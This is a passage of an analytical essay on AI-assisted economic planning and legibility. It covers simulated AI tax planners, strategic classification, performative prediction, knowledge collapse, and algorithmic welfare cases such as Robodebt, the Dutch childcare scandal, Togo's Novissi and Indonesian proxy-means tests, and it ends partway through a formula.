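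The planner learns at the same time. At the start of each of ten tax years, it sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. It can observe their trades but not their skill. Zheng and colleagues compared its taxes with those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax.

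| Measure of welfare | Gain over the Saez formula, 4 agents | Gain over the Saez formula, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, with more weight on low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

An earlier paper from the same project, also called *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16 percent gain on the second measure. Compared with an economy without taxes, its planner increased equality by 47 percent and reduced productivity by 11 percent.

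The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on the second-highest bracket led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone. This reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who earned too little to pay that rate. The AI planner could take such effects into account because it learned from results. It also raised welfare even though high earners had learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

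Optimists can fairly cite *The AI Economist* as a case where a planner dealt with a complicated society without simplifying it. But the planner could only change tax rates, so it had no opportunity to simplify anything. Zheng and colleagues also say their results are not ready for use in real policy.

A more recent project, *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaced the simple agents with language models. It simulated 100 workers with incomes and biographies based on American census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and a language model acting as planner adjusted seven tax rates. The planner's taxes raised measured welfare by 93 percent compared with actual federal rates. The researchers then searched for better rates and found a schedule that raised it by 114 percent, so the planner had found most of the available improvement.

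Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility, which shows that a planner that answers to voters can still neglect a minority.

*TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner did better than the Saez framework, so the ranking varies between simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the measure of welfare and on agents taking only the actions the model includes. Agents in Zheng's simulation cannot emigrate or hide their income, for example.

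A deeper objection is that a simulated society is fully legible by construction. Zheng's planner could not see skill, but the program calculated every agent's exact utility and rewarded the planner accordingly. Karten's planner received a summary of the workers' utilities directly. No government can measure welfare like this. The researchers could also rerun their economies many times, comparing billions of designs in Zheng's case. A simulation contains only what its programmers put into it, so a custom they never knew about isn't there for the planner to overlook. Hayek complained that economists who treat all the relevant knowledge as given "assume the problem away", and the same criticism applies here.

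*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) is a clear example of how such assumptions can decide a result. The study compares a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner won in all fifteen main test economies. In the first ten, its average score for welfare losses was 0.10, compared with 0.27 and 0.31 for the markets.

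The planner saw consumer demand with errors, but it had an exact table of the inputs each industry needed, and the market firms did not use this information. In a typical simulated economy, 41 percent of industries had no firm under the market system. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results do not establish that planning is better, and recommends giving both systems the same technology and basing the simulation on real data.

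A fairer test of the optimists' argument would also require the planner to discover something that only the residents know. Researchers could base a simulation on a real district, leave one important custom out of the planner's data, and let the planner read residents' accounts of their lives. If the planner discovered the custom and changed its plans, that would be evidence that a model can obtain the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind.

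Some critics would object to an AI tax planner even if it passed every such test. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that uses AI to find the taxes that best reduce economic inequality. They think such a system is possible, but argue that it would exclude other political values and override citizens' own sense of what they owe each other. They also see a benefit for democracy, because the government would have to state its goal precisely, and the public could then debate it.

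## What better models may still not supply

The shipper in Hayek's 1945 essay already knew which cargo ships had room, so a model that could read the shipper's messages could learn it too. Other information a planner needs is harder to get, because some of it is unknown until somebody tries something new and some of it changes as soon as the planner acts on it. People also disagree about what the planner should be trying to achieve.

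### Knowledge that comes from trying things

Hayek argues in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) that competition is useful only because nobody knows how it will turn out. Holding a race would be absurd if everyone knew who would win. Similarly, firms would not need to try out rival products if somebody already knew what customers wanted and the cheapest way to make it. For Hayek, even which things are goods has to be discovered through competition, whereas economists often start from a given stock of scarce goods.

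The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* uses the Sony Walkman as its main example. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched it in 1979 against the objections of the rest of the company, and Sony's surveys had consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. The essay argues that asking more consumers would not have led Sony to the product, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

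The economist Israel Kirzner adds that people can have all the facts and still miss an opportunity. The Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. She then sees that the toy is only some marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She knew about the marbles and the container, but it had not occurred to her to combine them. Kirzner calls the ability to notice such opportunities "alertness", and a planner with a complete list of facts might lack it too.

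The best reply is that AI systems can run trials too. Websites already test new designs on random samples of their visitors, and a planner could test a new crop or a new kind of clinic. A system that can generate and check millions of combinations might also be better than people at noticing the marbles, at least where checking is easy. The Walkman is also a weaker example than it looks, because Morita had seen people carry large stereos to the beach and play music in their cars, and a model could have found that evidence. He was also one executive overruling a large company's research department, and a planner could do the same.

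Competition also lets people who disagree each try their own idea. If a single planner's model had made the same prediction as Sony's surveys, there would have been no Walkman. A planner could avoid this by regularly funding ideas it expects to fail, but it would be spending other people's money, whereas an entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses his own. And if the planner tested a village layout, the people living there might not be free to leave.

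Running many cheap trials would answer much of this objection for things that people can try quickly and voluntarily, but more data about the past would not. A new maize variety takes a season to test, while Brasília took decades. It would also be hard to know how well the planner was doing, because nobody can count the discoveries it has missed. Hayek makes the same point about markets, and says we should compare them only with other available methods. That standard does not rule out AI, because AI changes which methods are available.

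### People who adapt to the rule

In the 1960s economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some hoped that governments could raise employment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms came to expect higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas generalized the point in what is now called the Lucas critique. People's decisions depend on the policy they live under, so a statistical relationship observed under one policy may break down when the government changes the policy to exploit it.

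Computer scientists study a similar problem, which they call strategic classification. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for sorting people, and a Contestant, who responds to the rule. In the standard version, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out in a survey of the field, a person with features x picks new features x′ to make

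f(x′) − c(x, x′)

as large as possible. Here f(x′) is what the rule gives to someone with features x′, and c is the cost of changing from x to x′.

Suppose an agency wants to give $300 to each of the 50 poor families in a town of 100 families. It cannot see who is poor, but its records show that poor families rarely have a vehicle registered in their name, so it gives the grant to every family without a registered vehicle. Some families then put their vehicle in a relative's name because the grant is worth more to them than the trouble of doing so.

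| | In the old records | After families adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Poor families with no registered vehicle | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Other families with no registered vehicle | 10 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Families the rule classifies correctly | 85 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| Share of grants that go to poor families | 82% | 58% |

The agency could retrain its model every year on new data, but that may not help. Suppose it can use only one sign at a time, and the only alternative to vehicles is a thatched roof. The roof rule classifies 70 families correctly, and nobody would change a roof to get the grant. After the first year, roofs look more accurate than vehicles, by 70 families to 63, so the agency switches. Families then put their vehicles back in their own names, the vehicle rule appears to be right for 85 families again, and the agency switches back. It would do best to keep using roofs, even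 though vehicles would then always look more accurate in its data.

A more capable planner could anticipate how people will game its rule. *Strategic Classification* (2015) compared an algorithm that accounts for gaming with a standard classifier that does not. But according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, finding the best possible rule is computationally intractable in general. The planner could also keep the rule secret, but *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that complete secrecy can hurt the institution as well as the people it classifies. The same paper notes that gaming does less damage when people mostly copy one another than when each person works out the best response.

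If an agency rewards people for finishing a training course, some of them will learn a useful skill rather than just game the rule. But a rule that is hard to cheat can also burden honest people. To keep a grant from people who don't deserve it, the agency may have to demand proof that is hard to produce, and the families who do deserve it then have to produce that proof too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under the standard assumption that people are perfectly rational, the most accurate rules impose the greatest burden of this kind.

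So more capability helps here, as does more data on how people respond to different rules. More records from before the rule existed would not help. The agency could also make poverty easier to measure by forbidding families to transfer vehicles or by requiring every claimant to live at one registered address. Both measures would be legibility-seeking, because the agency would have no use for them if it already knew who was poor.

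### Accurate predictions of an outcome the planner caused

A prediction can also change its own outcome when nobody is trying to cheat. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such predictions performative. Some are self-negating, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers fill it. Others are self-fulfilling, as when a website displays a video prominently because it expects a visitor to watch it.

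Morgenstern was too pessimistic about accuracy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast exactly matches the outcome it causes.

Machine learning has a version of this idea. Let D(θ) be the data that result when a planner uses model θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model θ does better on the data that θ* itself produced:

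Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower error when each is measured on its own data. In the grant example, the roof rule is optimal but not stable. A planner that keeps retraining its model will settle at a stable point if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

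A planner can be accurate at a bad stable point. Suppose it has to predict whether the 100 families in a village will stay for the next ten years, and it keeps the school open only if it expects most of them to. If it predicts that they will stay, the school stays open and 90 families remain. If it predicts that they will leave, the school closes and 95 families go. Each prediction is stable because the planner's later data will confirm that it was the better guess. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data the planner sees there never challenge its beliefs.

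The optimal model is no improvement in this example. Predicting that families will stay is wrong for 10 of them, while predicting that they will leave is wrong for only 5. Both definitions concern accuracy, and a planner that cared only about accuracy would prefer to close the school. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, it would reduce its error by steering people instead of learning about them.

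*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more realistic case, in which a hypothetical hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model distinguishes patients who live longer from those who die sooner at least as well as before.

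A model that helps patients can also start to look inaccurate. If doctors treat everyone it flags as likely to have a heart attack, and the treatment works, fewer of the predicted heart attacks will happen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that checking a model's accuracy after deployment cannot by itself show whether the model helped.

Designers could partly remedy this by changing how they score predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers methods that treat the outcome as fixed while the system chooses its prediction, so that the system gains nothing by favoring one self-fulfilling outcome over another. The system would then have no incentive to cause harm to make its predictions more accurate, but it would also have no incentive to prevent harm. Competition is another remedy, though a government planner would usually be a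 monopoly. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power to steer people, while two firms offering identical services have none.

More data of the same kind would only make the planner more certain that the village was doomed. The planner needs to know what would have happened if the school had stayed open, which it could learn by keeping some randomly chosen schools open. A capable planner with a welfare objective would have good reason to run that trial.

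### Advice that weakens its own sources

When a farmer tests a new way of draining a field, the farmer learns about that field and the neighbours learn a little about drainage. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens to the second kind of knowledge if AI supplies the first. Their mathematical model works as follows:

1. People choose how much effort to put into learning. The effort tells them about their own situation and also adds slightly to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
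2. A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge. Knowing your own field is worthless if you know nothing about farming.
3. AI gives accurate advice about each person's own situation, so people make less effort.
4. Less new general knowledge reaches the common stock, while the old knowledge goes out of date because the world keeps changing.
5. A smaller stock makes effort less rewarding, so people make even less of it.

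No individual has a reason to stop this, because each person's contribution to the common stock is too small to affect their own results.

Whether the stock of knowledge, X, can collapse to nothing depends on the elasticity of effort, k, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. When X is already small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X^(k/2). Knowledge therefore recovers if k is below 4 and keeps shrinking if k is above 4. For example, if X falls to a tenth of its size, the effort needed falls to a hundredth. With k = 2, the effort people make falls only to a tenth, so knowledge recovers. With k = 6, it falls to a thousandth, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

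Above that line, a community keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with more than a tipping-point amount, and loses all of it if it starts with less. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain level of accuracy, general knowledge disappears wherever the community started. Below the line there is no tipping point, but more accurate AI still reduces the stock of general knowledge. In both cases, under a further technical condition, welfare is highest at some limited level of accuracy and falls if the advice becomes more accurate than that.

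These results depend on strong assumptions. The basic version assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. AI can already produce new knowledge in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check each proof, but claims about soil or child care are harder to check. The results can also fail if AI gets much better at pooling what people learn.

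Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity. An elasticity above 4 would be a very sharp response, and training requirements would lower it in a profession such as medicine. The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Kallel and El Louadi accept that this fits the model but note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats. Programmers may also be spending the saved time on harder problems, and what they learn could add to general knowledge.

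The people in the model are also identical, and each generation makes its choice once and is then replaced. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations overlap and that including this overlap would change the main stability results. The model leaves out the reserve of knowledge held by a grandmother who still knows how to farm without the advice.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent collapse by adding noise to the AI's recommendations. If the stock is already too low, the regulator would first have to withhold recommendations for a period. This policy would be hard to explain to a farmer who lost a crop to deliberately bad advice. The researchers also find that better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare, which is a more useful result. But people can share what they learn without putting everything in one system. In *How AI Aggregation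 Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a separate model and find that replacing specialized local systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

More accurate personal advice from more capable models therefore makes this problem worse, but an AI that could do the farmers' experimenting for them would largely solve it.

### Disagreement about what counts as welfare

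Even a planner that knew exactly what everybody wants would need a way to combine their wishes. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is no fully satisfactory way to do this from people's rankings alone. A satisfactory method would turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society. It would put A above B if everyone does, and its order for A and B would depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that when there are three or more options, the only methods that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always win.

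Majority voting shows what goes wrong. Three equally large groups rank a clinic, a school and a road:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Clinic | School | Road |
| Parents | School | Road | Clinic |
| Traders | Road | Clinic | School |

Two of the three groups prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the road, and two prefer the road to the clinic. Whatever the planner builds, a majority would prefer one of the other two. A better model would not change this, since the planner already knows everyone's ranking.

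The usual reply to Arrow's theorem is that rankings leave out how strongly people feel. If the farmers are desperate for a clinic and the others barely care, the planner can add up the strengths of their preferences and build the clinic. The theorem does not rule this out. But the planner then has to decide whether one person's strong wish equals another's, which is a value judgment, like choosing the weights in the simple welfare objective.

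People can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Doctors disagreed about how cholera spread, and John Snow was right. Some philosophers think questions about welfare have true answers too. But Snow could count deaths, and nobody has proposed a count that would settle how to weigh a year of health against a family's attachment to its land.

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi about the novel *Red Plenty*, shows how this problem spreads through a whole plan. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming, a method for finding the plan that yields the most output from limited resources. To use it, planners first have to say how many towels they would give up for another lab coat, and so on for every product. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, such as three diapers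 for every towel, but somebody still has to choose them.

Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the details, and Shalizi argues that those details involve values just as much as the summary does. A dictator would do no better, because no single person has real preferences about millions of goods. Markets also involve a choice of values, one he considers ugly, because people's needs count in proportion to their money.

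More data and capability can help a planner learn what people disagree about, but they do not give it the authority to settle those disagreements. A language model could ask every citizen about towels and lab coats, or estimate their answers, which no committee could do. It could also help groups find compromises. But if the model filled in millions of details, it would be making many small value judgements that few people would check. People also change their minds when they see what they voted for, so they would need a way to reject a plan they had once supported.

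### The cost of computing a plan

Shalizi also doubted that any computer could find the best plan for a national economy. The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. The best general guarantee he could cite for a linear program with n variables and m constraints was a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, a problem with 1,000 times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as many steps. Accepting a rougher answer saves little, because ε enters only through a logarithm.

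In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each product in each place as a separate variable. With only 1,000 places, solving for the resulting 12 billion variables would take about 1,000 years. Setting the right prices and letting people trade is no easier, because as far as anyone knew, computing those prices took just as long.

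This part of the argument is much weaker now. Faster desktops explain little of that, because the generous assumption of one second already allowed for about a decade of improvement. But Shalizi's planner needed a machine only 1,000 times faster to finish within a year, and a large AI data centre is far more than 1,000 times as powerful as a desktop, although not every calculation can be split efficiently between chips. Algorithms have also improved. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published one whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37 instead of n^3.5. At that rate, 1,000 years would become about five months. Their algorithm is not practical as it stands, but it shows that Shalizi's 1,000 years was not a fixed limit. It also relies on fast matrix multiplication, for which AI systems have found new methods.

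Real economies are also not linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly the same with one passenger as with a hundred, and there is still no general method for finding the best plan when there are many fixed costs like this. But a planner may need only a good plan, and AI has made it more plausible that one can be found. Training a large neural network is itself a problem of this difficult kind, with billions of variables, and standard methods reliably find good solutions without any guarantee that they are the best.

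More computing power does not help if factory managers lie about what they can produce. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with that. His objection about values is also as strong as it was in 2012.

### Which objections give a planner a reason to simplify

A problem can make planning difficult without giving the planner an incentive to standardize people. The table applies the earlier test of whether the planner would still make a change if it could already see everything relevant.

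| Objection | What would help most | Does it encourage legibility-seeking? |
|---|---|---|
| Some knowledge comes only from trying things | Cheap, voluntary trials | Somewhat |
| People adapt to rules | Data on how people respond to different rules | Yes, strongly |
| Predictions change outcomes | Trials of the other decision | Yes, if the planner's score depends on accuracy |
| Advice weakens its own sources | AI that discovers general knowledge, and better sharing | Yes, in the long run |
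| People disagree about welfare | A fair way to decide | No |
| Plans take too long to compute | Faster computers and algorithms | Not strictly |

Trials encourage standardization because they are easier to run on similar people. If making households more alike reduced the variance of their results from 4 to 1, a planner comparing two policies would need only a quarter as many households. German foresters gained in the same way when they planted trees of one age and species. The incentive is modest, and the planner also has a reason to keep some variety, since it can't test a practice that has died out.

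The knowledge-collapse model suggests how the incentive to standardize could return. In the household example, the planner gained much more from standardizing the houses when its signal was poor. If people stopped producing the knowledge the planner needs to interpret its data, a good signal could gradually become poor. By then, fewer people might remember why the old houses had suited them, so there would be less resistance to replacing the houses.

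Disagreement is different because full information would not remove it. Even a planner that knew exactly what each person valued might want to make people's values more alike so that it could satisfy them all. That would be an attempt to change what people want, and many would object to it at least as much.

Simplifying an economy to make it easier to compute is a borderline case of legibility-seeking. A planner that cut the number of products from 12 million to 12,000 would make its calculation about 30 billion times shorter. It would have this reason to cut products even if it knew every fact about the economy, so the cut does not strictly count as legibility-seeking, though the distinction would probably not matter to someone who could no longer buy their usual shoes.

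## What algorithms in government have done so far

Governments already use algorithms to decide who gets aid and who has to pay it back, so we can check some of these arguments against real cases. These systems are much weaker than the planner in the household example. They score or sort people, and officials decide what happens next. But if poor information gives an agency a reason to simplify the people it serves, we should see some sign of this where agencies depend on patchy data.

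### High-tech modernism

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) use "high-tech modernism" to mean the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life. They compare it with the older bureaucracies that Scott described. Both sort people into categories, but a bureaucracy uses a few broad ones that everybody can name, such as "married" or "self-employed", while machine learning produces many narrow ones and keeps revising them. Netflix, for example, places each viewer in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and may move them after their next choice.

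Farrell and Fourcade accept part of the optimists' argument. They say machine learning discards much less information than a paper bureaucracy did. They also think governments no longer need someone like Georges-Eugène Haussmann, who cut wide boulevards through nineteenth-century Paris, because phones, purchases and doorbell cameras already make people visible.

They worry mainly that people may not know how an algorithm has classified them. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people sometimes grow into the categories others put them in and sometimes fight them. People can't deliberately do either if they don't know the category exists.

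American credit is the essay's best example. Until the 1970s, lenders openly considered sex, race and marital status. They also marked poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods on maps as bad risks, a practice called redlining, and anyone who looked at one of these maps could see the discrimination. After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders began scoring individuals, and some later models used signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial disparities can persist under individual scoring, but a rejected applicant can't easily find out what counted against them or who else the lender rejected for the same reason.

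Under the old planners, people usually noticed failures that officials ignored. Farrell and Fourcade fear that people will no longer notice them. But their evidence comes mostly from lenders and online platforms, whereas a government agency that demands money at least has to send a letter. They also do not measure how often people miss a bad classification or fail to contest it.

In *High-Tech Modernism*, a short reply, the economist and investor William Janeway (2023) finds the idea powerful but thinks it fits Western capitalist countries, and that a Chinese or Russian version would need a different analysis. He also doubts that the technology works as well as its reputation suggests. As a dataset grows, so does the number of accidental correlations in it, which makes real causes harder to pick out. The same pattern can also have different causes. For example, a phone battery might often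 be nearly empty because its owner is careless or because they have no electricity at home.

Janeway disagrees with Farrell and Fourcade most about politics. They read public anger at algorithms as a sign that the older order isn't quite dead. He suggests that it could be the start of a new resistance, and points to regulators who have turned to antitrust law and to the status of gig workers. Benefit scandals in two countries give him some support, because the victims found out and forced their governments to pay, though this took years.

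### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. This was difficult because benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, while the tax office's records gave annual earnings.

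The Robodebt scheme used income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings for the year evenly over 26 fortnights. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the "debt" was based on the gap between this average and the income the person had reported. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed the method for the official inquiry.

In a hypothetical example of how this went wrong, a worker is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives a $600 benefit in each. She then finds a job and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or $26,000 for the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight.

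| For each fortnight on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit she received | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| Total debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But a second worker who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, and reported none of it while claiming, would really owe $5,850. The two have the same annual income and received the benefit in the same months, so no statistical method could use those records alone to tell them apart. Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, says averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

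The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful, according to a library summary. The prime minister's statement, Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission as calling the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes says she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into use, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public.

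Better data would have prevented the false debts. Employers' pay records would have cleared the first worker at once. But the department could tell without a better model that it lacked these records, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The scheme went ahead anyway, and recipients had to disprove the debts, in some cases with payslips from five years earlier.

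Courts and tribunals were also slow to stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. The law was already adequate, but officials did not obey it and made claimants carry the burden of proof.

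Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every time they pay their staff. This is a mild form of legibility-seeking, because the reports give the tax office pay information it would otherwise lack. The reporting changed how businesses keep records but not the hours casual workers work. It also spares honest welfare claimants from having to reconstruct their earnings years later.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

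The Netherlands pays working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From about 2005 to 2019, its tax authority wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters. It could do this because of a missing signature or a small shortfall in the parents' own share of the bill, and it then reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, a family that received €10,000 and had to add €2,000 of its own might have to return the whole €10,000 if it could prove that it had paid only €1,800.

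From 2013, a learned model helped choose which applications officials checked. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the national data protection authority later ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials who checked a high-scoring application could not see why the model had picked it, which is close to what Farrell and Fourcade describe.

A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but perhaps still many. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 parents claiming a benefit are cheating, and a model catches 160 of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest parents. It would then flag 650 people, of whom 490, or about three-quarters, have done nothing wrong. If it flagged only 0.5 percent of the honest parents, 49 of the 209 people flagged would still be innocent. Such errors are tolerable if an official then phones to ask for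 a missing form, but disastrous if the agency stops the payments and demands everything back.

Some of the worst cases in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not depend on the tax authority's risk model. In one, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to about 300 families who used it. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. A parliamentary committee blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

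In the Australian scandal, officials broke a reasonable rule, while in the Dutch one they enforced a harsh rule that the courts had approved. Both agencies treated suspicion as proof. A better model could have reduced the number of suspicions and, in the Dutch case, removed an illegal input, but it would not have changed what the agencies did to the people they suspected.

The scandal may also have made Dutch families harder for the government to see. Fear of having to repay is now one of the reasons people give for not claiming benefits they are entitled to.

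### Cash aid in Togo

Togo's use of learned models is a more encouraging example. When the government locked down the economy in 2020, it wanted to send money to people who could no longer work, but it had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. Its aid programme, Novissi, first used the voter roll to find people with informal jobs around the capital and paid them roughly $10 every two weeks by phone.

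For the next phase, in the countryside, the government and the charity GiveDirectly used a method that Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, developed and then evaluated:

1. A model estimated the wealth of every square of land 2.4 kilometres across from satellite images. The government used the averages to choose the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts.
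2. Researchers surveyed a sample of phone subscribers about their living conditions. A second model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty, and then scored every subscriber.

The budget covered 29 percent of the people in those cantons, so Aiken and colleagues asked how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would miss. They also simulated a nationwide programme.

| Method | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, simulated national programme |
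|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Novissi's original list of informal jobs | 78% | 76% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Ten-question household scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Formula based on detailed household data | No data | 37% |

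Targeting by phone data was the best option the government had for the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. The last two methods would have done better nationally, but they needed a register that did not exist. The old occupational category did worse than chance at finding the poorest, but it was meant to find people the lockdown had put out of work. The rural figures also depend on a survey-based estimate of poverty, which explained only about 48 percent of the variation in household consumption.

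When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 percent, which erased most of the model's gain over choosing by district. An agency that relies on such a model therefore has to keep surveying people.

Many people were left out before the model was applied. Only a third of rural women had their own phone, compared with 71 percent of rural men. About 40 percent of eligible people tried to register. Of everyone who tried, eligible or not, 28 percent never succeeded. Registration required basic reading and digital skills and took four attempts on average. Aiken and colleagues could not match 27 percent of registrations to any phone history, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or used old ones that were rarely active. Some may have bought a card so they could claim.

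### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Every few years, Indonesian officials visit about 25 million households to ask what they own, then use a secret formula to decide which are poor enough for aid. This is in effect a tax on owning things the formula treats as signs of wealth. Hanna and Olken, two of the researchers who studied the system, estimated that the tax would equal about 15 percent of extra consumption if households fully understood it.

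*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2015 experiment in which the researchers worked with the government to vary the questionnaire at random. Some provinces got a question about flat-screen televisions, and the others got one about the number of rooms in the house. Six months later, a separate national survey asked everyone about both. That survey had no role in deciding who got aid, but people in the television provinces were 15 percent less likely to say they owned a flat-screen television.

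If people had really given up televisions, sales would have had to fall by about 61 percent, but shop records showed no fall. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that at least 96 percent of the change was in what people told the survey. A year later, even the change in answers had disappeared. A second question, about SIM cards, had no detectable effect on either answers or ownership.

The French window tax, by contrast, changed how peasants built their houses. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that formulas with dozens of variables distort behaviour less than simple rules, such as GiveDirectly's early policy of paying families with thatched roofs. They did not test the two kinds of rule against each other, and a television is also easier to hide than a window is to brick up. But if they are right, the complexity that stops people from contesting a score also discourages them from changing how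 they live to suit it.

The survey answers did create a problem for the government, because Indonesia uses the same survey to measure poverty. Its attempt to get better information about poor households briefly made its information about the whole country less accurate.

### Publishing the rule in Kenya

Most work on strategic classification has been theoretical. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, seem to have been the first to build a rule that accounts for gaming and test it on real people.

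In their model, a person's natural behaviour is x₀, the rule pays β for each extra unit, and moving away from x₀ costs ½c(x − x₀)². The person does best by choosing

x = x₀ + β/c

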